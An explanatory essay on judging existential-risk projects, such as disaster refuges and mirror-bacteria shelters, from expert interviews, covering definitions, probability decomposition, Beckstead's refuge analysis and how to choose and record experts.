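# Judging existential-risk projects when the evidence is mostly expert conversation

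## The decision and the evidence available for it

An existential-risk project is intended to lower the chance of a disaster that would end humanity or ruin its future for good. It can be a research programme, a policy campaign, a building or a new organisation. The foundations, governments and individual donors that fund such projects want advice before they pay. The evaluator who advises them typically has a written proposal, a few weeks and a thin literature with no studies of the project or anything much like it. Much of what the evaluator learns therefore comes from talking to people who know the field.

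*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early look at the whole area by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drew mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Open Philanthropy knew of no reliable estimate of the overall risk, and lacked a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce it and of the track record of the organisations already at work. The write-up was a "shallow investigation", which the grantmaker uses to decide what to study further. Two conversations are a defensible basis for that decision, but would be a weak basis for a large grant. There were also few other people to ask, since the two largest organisations devoted to the general subject had budgets of about $1.1 million a year each.

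### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. This definition is close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). A global catastrophe does very great harm worldwide, but humanity may recover. Bostrom's examples of disasters humanity could endure are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade.

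The first definition covers more than extinction because, as Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes with survivors would be about as bad. Her examples include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and an oppressive world government that technology makes permanent. A drawback of the wider definition is that nobody living through such an event could be certain that it qualified, since a dictatorship that looked permanent might still fall.

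Others define existential risk differently. A 2022 American law limits it to human extinction, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Some researchers use "extinction" for any fall in the population below a threshold such as 5,000. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. If one expert says 5 per cent, thinking of such a slowdown, and another says 0.5 per cent, thinking of extinction, they may not disagree. The evaluator therefore has to specify the event before asking for its probability.

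An expert conversation is an informal interview or exchange in which an expert gives their judgement rather than a published result. Phone calls, email exchanges and comments on a draft all count.

The effects of existential-risk projects are small enough to measure in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. Suppose a hazard has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and a project would remove one two-hundredth of that chance. The reduction is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or one basis point.

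A grant may achieve less than the project it funds. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the money or work and what would have happened without it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that another funder would have paid for identical work, the expected counterfactual effect of the grant falls to 0.4 basis points. The estimate also depends on how risk would change without the project. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, read most risk estimates as assuming "business as usual", in which people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though economic development can also make global systems more fragile. If the baseline risk is set too high, every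 project that reduces that risk looks more effective than it is.

### Why ordinary evidence is missing

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so researchers cannot count how often one follows from given conditions. The absence of past catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Beard and colleagues take the case of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing no such strike in a century is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent, and an analyst with only that century's record would underestimate the danger. If astronomers have seen asteroids of that size pass close by, the analyst can use those near misses to improve the estimate. The record is further biased for events that would have left no observers, because anyone who examines the past will find that humanity survived it, however large the risk was. Researchers call this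 bias the anthropic shadow.

Success is just as hard to observe. Suppose a project lowers this century's risk from 2.00 to 1.99 per cent, so that humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 98.00 to 98.01 per cent. Survival would then favour the hypothesis that the project worked over the hypothesis that it failed by a factor of 0.9801/0.9800, or about 1.0001, which is almost no evidence. People also respond to warnings, so a sound forecast of danger can prompt precautions that make it look wrong.

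Testing whether a project prevents a global catastrophe would require a comparison group, and there is only one world. Researchers can usually test only a single link in the chain from the project to the catastrophe. For example, some experiments make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them. A trial could measure whether better training reduces infections among laboratory staff, but not how often an infected worker would start a global pandemic. Evaluators have to rely on judgement for that step, and their estimates can differ greatly. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of this research that used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that containment fails. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

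Many proposals are also the first of their kind. Unlike vaccination campaigns, refuges (shelters meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe) have no record of earlier attempts that an evaluator can consult. Some ideas have even less precedent. Willis and colleagues list tents in the stratosphere to contain the material a supervolcano ejects, and they know of no credible way to prevent the eruption.

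Evidence is scarcer for some hazards than for others. Using astronomical observations and the geological record, Willis and colleagues report that a globally devastating asteroid impact happens about once every 10 million years. They estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years. The direct effects of nuclear weapons are well understood, but published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence on laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens. In 2024, Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modelling of AI risk and little empirical evidence about its likelihood or consequences.

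Even when a risk is well studied, evidence about whether it would cause extinction is often missing. Shulman pointed out to Open Philanthropy that estimates of asteroid impacts exist, but researchers rarely estimate the chance that an impact would cause extinction. He added that people who believe the risks are large are more likely to write about them, which gives an evaluator reason to suspect that published estimates tend to be too high.

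### What an expert can supply

People in medicine have argued for decades about what role experts should play when trials are lacking. According to JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, proponents of evidence-based healthcare rejected opinion as a basis for decisions from the start. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, 2019) more usefully defines evidence as facts, actual or asserted, that someone intends to use in support of a conclusion, and opinion as a view or judgement. For example, a surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence. Saying that the operation is effective would be an opinion, even if it was based on those patients.

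The distinction carries over to existential-risk projects, with more categories. The remarks below are invented and concern an imagined training scheme for virus laboratories.

| What the expert supplies | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | "We logged four accidental infections in ten years." | Evidence |
| Technical constraint | "The sealed rooms hold six people, so a course for sixty takes ten sessions." | Evidence if the expert can name the measurement or calculation behind it, otherwise opinion |
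| Causal explanation | "Staff skip steps because they are short of time." | Opinion about evidence; the incidents behind it are evidence |
| Forecast | "The scheme would halve infections in five years." | Opinion about evidence |
| Value judgement | "Better vaccines are worth a small risk of escape." | Opinion about what matters, with no bearing on whether the scheme works |
| Report of colleagues' views | "Most virologists I know think the danger exaggerated." | Second-hand evidence of what they think; on the danger itself, still opinion |

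Expert opinion often rests on evidence, and the evaluator's job is to find it. Ponce and colleagues (2017), in *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, examined 2,390 recommendations in medical guidelines, 907 of which were labelled "expert opinion". For 91 per cent of these, the guideline gave no reason for the label. When the guidelines did cite evidence, it most often came from studies of a somewhat different question, but a reader who saw only the label could not have distinguished an informed extrapolation from a guess.

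Questioning experts can reveal the basis for their views. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts tended to dispute that this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. They reached a reasonable degree of consensus, and only one still held that the event was impossible, arguing that public health responses would always suffice. That answer is far more useful than "impossible" alone, because it is a causal claim that an evaluator can compare with past epidemics.

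The medical model only partly fits existential risk. Schünemann and colleagues asked experts on a rare blood-clotting disease to record on a form how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment had. The researchers rated the certainty of the resulting evidence as very low, even though the experts had watched patients recover or die. An expert on engineered pandemics has seen laboratory accidents, budgets and the habits of officials, which all come near the beginning of the causal chain. Nearly all the evidence about the later links consists of explanations and forecasts.

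### Conversation beside the other methods

Expert conversation is an alternative to several more formal methods of quantifying these risks. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard from 66 sources. Of these sources, 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. In their review, Beard and colleagues rate each method on four criteria: how well it uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group can apply it (accessibility), and whether the result helps with policy and communication (utility).

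| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Historical frequencies and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
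| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Historical frequencies are easy to calculate and look objective, but they depend on how an analyst reads the record. Many volcanologists consider one widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt to be pessimistic. Where the record has no event large enough, researchers argue by analogy from smaller ones. For example, some have assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a curve on which very large events are rare but not negligible, and used that curve to estimate the probability of an attack far worse than any so far. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

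Large models of the climate or of epidemics score best, but few evaluators could adapt one in a few weeks, and most were not designed for extreme outcomes. Fault trees are more manageable. These diagrams work backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and they can show where a preventive step would act. Bayesian networks extend the idea to failures that depend on one another, but they require somebody to supply many more probabilities. Surveys gather many opinions, though respondents in a close-knit field may not have formed theirs independently.

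An expert conversation falls somewhere between one person's opinion and structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts and combining them. A casual chat deserves the poor marks the review gives to individual opinion. An evaluator who fixes the definitions, asks for reasons and records the expert's uncertainty moves closer to structured elicitation, and can do so within the time available. The marks are the reviewers' informal assessments of how well each method estimates the likelihood of a hazard. Forecasting tournaments, which have put questions about extinction to generalists with good records since the review appeared, also mostly address the hazard. The evaluator's main question, which the marks do not cover, is how much a given project would change that likelihood. Conversation has an advantage there, because an expert can read the proposal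 and point out, for example, that a ministry already does the same work.

Results from one method can inform another, but researchers disagree about how. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who reviewed the field earlier, proposed showing experts the results of all the other methods before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would make diverse perspectives converge and lose some of their insight. The objection is strongest when the other results are themselves guesses. An asteroid expert who ignored the geological record, by contrast, would lose information without gaining any useful independence.

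The evaluator first splits the proposal into claims small enough to check one at a time, chooses experts for each, interviews them, and records what they said and what they based it on. The evaluator then finds out how accurate such experts have been on comparable questions and combines their views, allowing for how much they have learned from one another. The evaluator uses the combined view to estimate the risk reduced per dollar, then corrects the estimate, usually downwards, because the projects that look best tend to include some that have been overrated. The final choice is whether to fund the project, pay for a pilot, do more research or refuse, and the evaluator should tell the funder how uncertain that choice is.

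## Splitting a proposal into claims that can be checked

No single expert could confirm that a refuge would protect humanity from extinction, because that depends on how a disease might spread, how long a sealed building can run, what governments already have underground, and how a few hundred survivors would live afterwards. Splitting the proposal into separate claims (decomposition) lets the evaluator ask a relevant expert about each one and see which claims nobody can judge.

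Six claims cover most existential-risk projects. For refuges they are:

| Claim | What would count as evidence | Could an expert know it? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular catastrophe could kill nearly everyone or stop civilisation recovering | A described course of events: what kills people, how it reaches them, how long the danger lasts | In part. A virologist can judge whether a pathogen could spread that way, but has never seen one do so |
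| It has a certain probability | Past frequencies, near misses, known weapons programmes | For asteroids, yes. For an engineered pandemic, an expert can offer only a forecast |
| People in the refuge would survive and help civilisation recover when others could not | Records of isolated communities, population genetics, studies of past collapses | Only in pieces. Nobody has watched an industrial society restart |
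| Somebody can build the refuge and keep it working | Prototypes, supplier quotes, maintenance records of bunkers and submarines | Yes, apart from its performance in the catastrophe itself |
| Nobody else provides the same protection, or soon will | Inventories, budgets, government plans | Yes, unless the plans are secret |
| The refuge would not do harm that outweighs its benefit | Effects of similar projects on politics, spending and behaviour | In part. Experts can name ways it might backfire more easily than they can measure them |

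Each claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The refuge will be robust" is too vague, because it is compatible with almost any evidence. A better claim is "Forty people can live there for two years without a delivery," which a submarine engineer could dispute and a trial could test.

Someone who knows one claim in a proposal well may have no expertise in the next. The manual *Surviving mirror life* concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. The manual's writer has run thousands of air-leakage tests on buildings. The writer is fairly confident about how to keep contaminated air out of North American houses by pressurising them, is less confident about houses in most other places, and declines to judge how likely a release is. An evaluator could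 rely on this person about air leaks but would need a microbiologist to assess the threat.

### Beckstead's analysis of refuges

Robin Hanson, Jason Matheny and Karim Jebari had each argued that refuges could help humanity survive a near-extinction event. Matheny pointed out that the Americas and Polynesia were each first populated by fewer than 100 people, so even a refuge for 100 people might be enough. A refuge would cost a lot per life saved, but might cost very little per future generation allowed to exist. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) examined whether this case holds up.

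Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet on three conditions. A global catastrophe has to occur, the people in the refuge have to survive it, and they then have to be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He goes through the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and considers whether the second and third conditions would plausibly hold in each case, but he does not estimate how likely any of the catastrophes is.

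The third condition depends on who else would survive. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers with four and a half months of food, reportedly with room for the whole population and a million more people. At least nine countries have bunkers intended to keep their governments running. Radius Engineering, a private builder, had completed 1,100 shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who could infect them.

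These substitutes have weaknesses. Officials might not reach a bunker before the missiles landed, and Mount Weather, an American government bunker, started as an all-male facility, so it would have been poorly suited to repopulating the country. Still, a new refuge would add much less than it would in a world with no protection.

Beckstead next removed the catastrophes in which a refuge would make little difference. Hostile aliens or a runaway AI could probably destroy any survivors, and self-replicating nanotechnology or certain physics disasters would probably leave none. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too weak to threaten human survival. Rock breaks before an earthquake can grow much beyond magnitude 9.6, roughly the size of the 1960 Chile earthquake. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts would damage the environment for so long that sheltering would help little.

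He found only two scenarios in which people in refuges might plausibly be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction. One is the use of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive material. According to the public record, nobody has ever built one, and a 1950 analysis found that the material was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone. The occupants might also have to stay inside for decades, but existing shelters generally hold at most about a year of food.

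The other is a pandemic engineered to kill all humans. To leave only the refuge alive, it would also have to reach the uncontacted peoples, perhaps through animals or by being sprayed on them from aircraft. Beckstead thought a weaker version more plausible, in which others would survive but only the people in the refuge could rebuild an advanced civilisation. Some historians think that industrial society arose from an unusual set of cultural practices, which hunter-gatherers might never reproduce. Even on that view, people who had those practices might fail to rebuild.

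Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war belong in a different group, because many people would survive the initial disaster and then face a food crisis. A refuge would add little to the world's food, since grain stores, livestock and fisheries would hold far more. Its advantage would be isolation. If there were enough food for some people but not for everyone, fighting or pressure to share might leave nobody with enough. A secret, well-stocked refuge could escape both, but so could an armed group that seized a grain store.

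In a social collapse, the refuge would hold only a tiny share of the surviving people, tools and skills. Hanson suggested filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, but many such people would survive elsewhere. A refuge might be unusual in having skilled people, food and equipment in one place, under one organisation, while other survivors are scattered.

Beckstead concluded that it was "very doubtful" that a period of intense destruction would leave only people in refuges alive. He thought it "somewhat doubtful" that they would be crucial to recovery from a global food crisis or social collapse. He thought isolation and coordination were the most promising benefits of refuges and might be worth more analysis. He also conjectured, without setting out the case in detail, that other work would do more to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. His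 examples were conventional biosecurity and nuclear security, larger reserves of the skills, capital and food needed for reconstruction, and tests of ways to increase food production quickly in a crisis.

These conclusions rest on different kinds of support. Anyone can check the inventory of existing shelters. The claim that refuges would rarely be decisive is a judgement about each scenario, and the comparison with other work is a guess that Beckstead labels as one. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) endorsed an earlier version of the analysis, which drew partly on an interview with a writer on British bunkers. Its reasons were that the world already has a fairly high level of shelter protection and that few threats would kill everyone except people in a bunker. Both reasons come largely from Beckstead's own review, so the funder's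 endorsement is not independent confirmation.

### Refuge projects since 2022

Interest revived during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new philanthropy, listed biological weapons shelters among the ideas it wanted to support. In 2022 a working group drafted a provisional plan and asked for help through Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The group's two biggest bottlenecks were the lack of a strong candidate for chief executive and technical requirements that weren't detailed enough. Both concern whether anyone could build and run the refuge, which Beckstead's scenarios had barely covered.

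In June 2022 the engineer Ulrik Horn launched a separate project in Sweden to build shelters against biological weapons. Its founders argued that a refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and give little or no feedback on whether it worked, because nobody can test one in an extinction-level pandemic. They therefore wanted to consult a broad range of experts before choosing a design. They planned to collect 100 ideas, score them independently and investigate the best. In a preliminary ranking, support for isolated communities, especially on small islands, scored 7.8 and an underground bunker scored 5.3.

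Wide consultation makes sense before spending a large sum that nobody can recover. Ventilation engineers, epidemiologists and people who have lived in confined stations can find faults in a design while changes are still cheap. But they cannot supply the missing feedback. Even if a hundred reviewers approved the air filters, we might still have no good reason to believe that the occupants would later rebuild civilisation.

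About 25 people interested in shelters met near Oxford in August 2022 for the SHELTER Weekend. One question on the agenda, according to *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* (2022), was what scale shelters would need to be useful beyond the natural, public and private ones that already exist. In his report on the meeting, *Sheltering humanity against x-risk*, Korhonen (2022) concluded that shelters able to protect even a small group reliably from an otherwise extinction-level catastrophe were probably infeasible. He also concluded that shelters for the rich and powerful would probably increase the overall risk, because people who expected to escape would have less reason to prevent a disaster. The strategies with the most support were protecting crucial facilities, such as those that make medicines, and helping relatively isolated communities.

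Korhonen also reported broad agreement that most existential risks would involve several interacting causes. Beckstead had considered only one catastrophe at a time, partly because two independent ones are very unlikely to coincide. That reason does not apply when one disaster helps cause the next, as when a pandemic stops a government from responding to a food shortage. His analysis therefore does not establish how much refuges would help in such a chain of events.

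*Biodefense Shelters*, written later by another participant under the pseudonym Vaniver, calls the weekend a "successful failure" because the group investigated an option, found it had low value and mostly stopped spending on it. Nobody raised a hand when Vaniver asked who would live in a shelter or move their family into one. Several islands already offer similar protection. Ships reach the Pitcairn Islands about once a year, so if the world took six months to notice a deadly pandemic, the islanders would have roughly an even chance of hearing about it before the next landing. A new shelter would add one more refuge to several, which is worth much less than creating the first. FTX, the cryptocurrency company behind the fund, collapsed soon afterwards, which removed the main prospective buyer.

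COVID-19 also provided evidence about whole territories that kept a disease out. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of the pandemic, and The Star described their results in *China and Western Australia hailed as pandemic refuges despite lacking geographic advantage* (2022). China succeeded as a refuge despite significant exposure to the virus, but it imposed extensive restrictions on its population. Baum and Adams took its success to show the value of being able to suppress outbreaks as well as avoid them. The study is good evidence that a government can keep infections low for two years, though against a virus far less deadly than the ones refuge advocates fear. It doesn't show whether survivors could rebuild, because the rest of the world continued to function and trade.

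Mirror bacteria then became a new reason to build shelters. Wind could carry them to people who never meet outsiders, so remote peoples and islands might no longer be safe. That weakens one of Beckstead's main objections to refuges. It may strengthen another, because he thought refuges were of little use against long-term environmental damage, and microbes that persisted in soil for decades would resemble such damage. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the probability that a release would be catastrophic was more than 10 per cent, but not necessarily more than 80. He also estimated a 1 to 3 per cent chance that a biological catastrophe of any kind would threaten human survival within our lifetimes.

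By December 2024, Horn had replaced the expensive refuge with an inflatable plastic room supplied with filtered air, which he described in *Last Line of Defense*. He still thought most effort should go into preventing the release of mirror bacteria. An evaluator can check his calculation of how well the filters must work. On his cautious, rounded figures, four people would draw in at most 100,000 cubic metres of air a year. In the worst dust storms, a cubic metre of air holds about 10 million microbes, so a trillion would reach the filters. For the chance of even one getting through to be at most 1 per cent, the filters could pass no more than one in 100 trillion.

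Horn's evidence comes from tests at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, of filters used in series to keep plutonium dust out of the air. On average, the filters let through one particle in a trillion. By his figures, filters of that quality would admit about one microbe a year, so the chance of at least one getting through in a given year is 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹). Horn is fairly certain that the method can reach the higher standard, and he may be right, but the tests he cites do not show that it can.

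The cost estimate also depends on how many people share a shelter. Horn puts materials at about $7,700 a person for six people, using supplier quotes for some parts and his own estimates for others. With the four people in his filter calculation, the same prices come to $11,000 each. He also identified problems that could be settled only by building a working unit, such as how to remove up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in. He planned to build the first unit in early 2025, and a funder considering the shelters now should ask for its test results. One reader objected that the main danger from mirror bacteria is to the food supply, which a shelter does not protect.

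By 2026 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was looking for people to develop cheaper protection that untrained households could make themselves. Its biosecurity staff wanted tested instructions for turning a bedroom into a cleanroom that would cut particles at least a thousandfold for a week or more. Early trials with tape and towels had cut them about thirtyfold. *Surviving mirror life* calls for filters that remove 99.999 per cent of fine particles, a 100,000-fold reduction, while Horn wants a 100 trillion-fold reduction. The targets differ partly because Horn wants to exclude every microbe for a year. The rest of the difference depends on how many microbes the air would contain and how few would cause an infection. Those two questions would be a better subject for the next expert interview than the price of plastic.

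### When multiplying the steps misleads

Once a proposal is in pieces, it is tempting to give each piece a probability and multiply. This can go badly wrong. Vaniver's favourite idea from the weekend was a self-sufficient farm on an island, where young people doing national service would live under strict quarantine. Suppose the plan needs five things to go right: a government agrees, it finds a suitable island, the farm feeds its workers, the staff keep to the quarantine for decades, and nobody infected lands before news of an outbreak arrives. If an evaluator gives each step an invented probability of 70 per cent, the chance that all five succeed is

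0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but small errors in the guesses change the result a lot. At 60 per cent a step the product is 8 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 33 per cent, so an evaluator who is slightly too pessimistic about every step can make a reasonable plan look hopeless. The result also depends on the number of steps. If someone splits the same plan into ten steps and still gives each 70 per cent, the product falls to 3 per cent. To keep it at 17 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 84 per cent, and people who are guessing may not make that adjustment.

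Some of the error comes from treating the steps as independent. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A government that has agreed to the farm, found an island and made the farm work is probably competent and committed, so it is also more likely to maintain the quarantine. If the first step has a probability of 70 per cent and each of the four later steps has a probability of 90 per cent given success so far, the chance of overall success is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46 per cent. Success at one step can also make the next harder, for example if the most isolated island has the worst soil.

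Leaving out alternative routes to success always biases the estimate down. Suppose the evaluator realises that the organisers could instead help an island that already supports a farming community to prepare its own quarantine. If this second route also has a 17 per cent chance, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.168)² = 0.308, or about 31 per cent.

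The gain is smaller if the routes share steps. If the organisers have a backup only for finding an island, and that backup also has a 70 per cent chance of working, the probability of completing that step rises to 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. The probability that the whole plan works is then 0.7⁴ × 0.91, or about 22 per cent.

By contrast, an alternative that exists without the project lowers the project's value. If there were a 50 per cent chance that people elsewhere would survive and rebuild independently of the farm, the farm's 17 per cent chance of success would raise humanity's prospects by only about 8 percentage points. Submarines and uncontacted peoples are such alternatives in Beckstead's analysis, and his third condition already allows for them. An evaluator who asks for the probability of that condition and then applies a further discount for existing shelters counts them twice.

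A refuge can also help in more than one kind of catastrophe. When the catastrophes are alternatives to one another, the evaluator should multiply along each chain and then add the results:

reduction in risk = sum over catastrophes of P(catastrophe) × P(refuge survives it) × P(recovery depends on the refuge, given that it survives)

Suppose an extreme engineered pandemic has a probability of 0.5 per cent, the refuge has a 60 per cent chance of surviving it, and recovery would then depend on the refuge in 5 per cent of cases. Multiplying these gives 0.00015, or 1.5 basis points. For a global food crisis with a probability of 1 per cent, an 80 per cent chance that the refuge survives and a 1 per cent chance that recovery then depends on it, the result is 0.8 basis points. The total is 2.3 basis points, and an evaluator who considered only the pandemic would have missed about a third of it.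 These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that survivors who can bring about a recovery do so. An evaluator would also have to subtract any harm the refuge causes.

Beckstead eliminated scenarios in words, without assigning probabilities, which avoided a false impression of precision. This works when a condition clearly fails, as it does for earthquakes. It works less well for possibilities he considered doubtful but did not rule out, because the probabilities of several unlikely routes can add up, and words such as "somewhat doubtful" do not show how large the total is.

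An evaluator can reduce these errors by dividing the plan into a few large steps, listing the routes to success before estimating any of them, and asking for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Asking for a direct estimate of the whole plan before multiplying also helps. If an expert gives the island farm a 40 per cent chance but their own steps multiply to 17 per cent, they may have an unwritten backup route in mind, or they may have overlooked how many things have to go right.

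## Choosing, interviewing and recording experts

After breaking a proposal into parts, the evaluator has to find people who know about each part. Open Philanthropy's shallow investigations are a well-documented example. For each cause, staff interviewed experts, read background material and answered the same three questions: what the problem is, what could be done about it, and who else is working on it.

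In its 2014 write-up on global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy also listed questions for further work and described its process, which it called "rather cursory". It linked to dated notes from both conversations and quoted them in footnotes beside the claims they supported, so a reader can see, for example, that the suggestions for protecting humanity drew on what Baum said. The notes also reveal a weakness, because each of the two interviewees worked for one of the seven organisations that the write-up lists as working on the subject. Such people know the field well, but they stand to gain if a funder decides that the field needs more money.

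The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, works in much the same way today. According to its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), it has looked at hundreds of causes since 2012 and still conducts shallow investigations, although most of the published ones date from 2013 to 2016. If a cause looks promising, an investigator writes a full literature review, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes exploratory grants.

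Interviews also inform individual grants. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Deena Mousa, who works on global health, describes phoning a potential grantee and then perhaps asking a specialist for a half-hour call. She sometimes asks the specialist for the strongest case against the project. After gathering more data and speaking to a few more experts, she roughly calculates whether the grant is likely to clear the funding bar, the minimum benefit per dollar that the funder requires.

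### Whom to ask

AIM's *Expert interviews*, a guide from an organisation that helps to start charities, treats expert input as secondary evidence, which is only as good as the studies and experience behind it. Since knowledge of one claim may not carry over to the next, the imagined training scheme for virus laboratories would need at least five kinds of expert:

| Claim | Who would know | What they probably could not judge |
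|---|---|---|
| Training reduces mistakes | A safety officer who has retrained laboratory staff | Whether mistakes have the same causes in other countries |
| Fewer mistakes mean fewer infections | Someone who has investigated laboratory infections | How many infections nobody reported |
| An infected worker could start a pandemic | An epidemiologist who has traced outbreaks | How a pathogen that has never circulated would spread |
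| Laboratories would adopt the scheme | A laboratory director, or someone who introduced similar training in nuclear plants | How dangerous an escape would be |
| Nobody else would pay for it | An official at the responsible ministry | What the next government will do |

Some of the most useful experts have never heard of the proposal. When Nick Beckstead wanted to know whether survivors of a catastrophe would industrialise again, he asked two historians whether the Industrial Revolution had been inevitable. David Christian thought its most general features were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge, but stressed that most historians did not share his view. Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe, other countries would probably never have developed antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Neither was judging a project he might want to encourage, and their disagreement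 showed Beckstead that re-industrialisation was uncertain.

People who have tried something similar know about practical problems that a proposal may leave out, such as staff turnover or a ministry that takes two years to sign a contract. Those whose attempts failed are worth the extra effort of finding them, which is harder because their organisations have often closed. Historians of earlier attempts can also help. For his study of refuges, Beckstead spoke to Nick McCamley, who had written a book on Britain's Cold War bunkers. McCamley said that the bunkers held at most three months of food and that the government sold them off between 1998 and 2004. He also believed that adequate bunkers would be prohibitively expensive today, but an engineer would be a better source on that because McCamley's research had been mainly historical.

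An informed critic is someone who understands the case for the project and still rejects it. Finding one can take deliberate effort, as Beckstead's interviews about space colonisation show. Anders Sandberg, who had published on the subject, told him that it was feasible and recommended Geoffrey Landis and Robert Zubrin, the founder of a society that campaigns for settling Mars. Both agreed that colonisation was possible in principle, but they had been recommended by someone who already thought it feasible. Beckstead then spoke to the novelist Charles Stross, whom his contacts had recommended as one of the best-informed pessimists. Stross was highly sceptical that colonisation was feasible without radical advances in AI or in copying minds onto computers.

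### Who ends up answering

Asking experts to recommend other experts is quick, and people inside a field often know who does the best work, but they tend to recommend colleagues with similar assumptions. An evaluator can ask every interviewee to name someone competent who would disagree, and should find at least a few people another way, such as through a professional society's membership list. The evaluator can decide how much weight to give overlapping opinions later, when combining them.

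Sceptics may also be less willing than supporters to be interviewed, since someone who thinks an idea is silly has little reason to spend an hour on it. Suppose that 30 of 100 qualified experts think a project is worth funding and 70 do not. If 60 per cent of the supporters and 20 per cent of the sceptics accept an interview, the evaluator will speak to 18 supporters and 14 sceptics. Support will then be 56 per cent among interviewees, compared with 30 per cent among all 100 experts. If the evaluator logs everyone they approached, including who refused and why, readers can at least see how large this difference could be.

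A conference can have the same problem. Open Philanthropy began investigating AI risk, hoping to hear what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. It paused the investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with such risks, was planning a conference on the subject, and two people attended on its behalf. An open letter that followed the conference persuaded Open Philanthropy that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks worth preparing for. The letter was good evidence that such people existed, but it could not show how many of their colleagues disagreed, because neither the guest list nor the signatures included people who declined.

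Experts' financial interests are hard to allow for. An expert who hopes for a grant may praise the funder's existing projects, exaggerate how neglected their own subject is, or avoid criticising a colleague who will later review their application. An evaluator can ask about these interests at the start and look for some experts who don't need the funder's money, such as retired officials or researchers in neighbouring fields.

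Critics may also fear for their careers. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that existing approaches to studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a version published as a book chapter in 2024, they objected that the field's historically dominant approach defines existential risk through moral views that most people do not hold. If they are right, interviewing only people in the field would miss objections that outsiders would raise at once.

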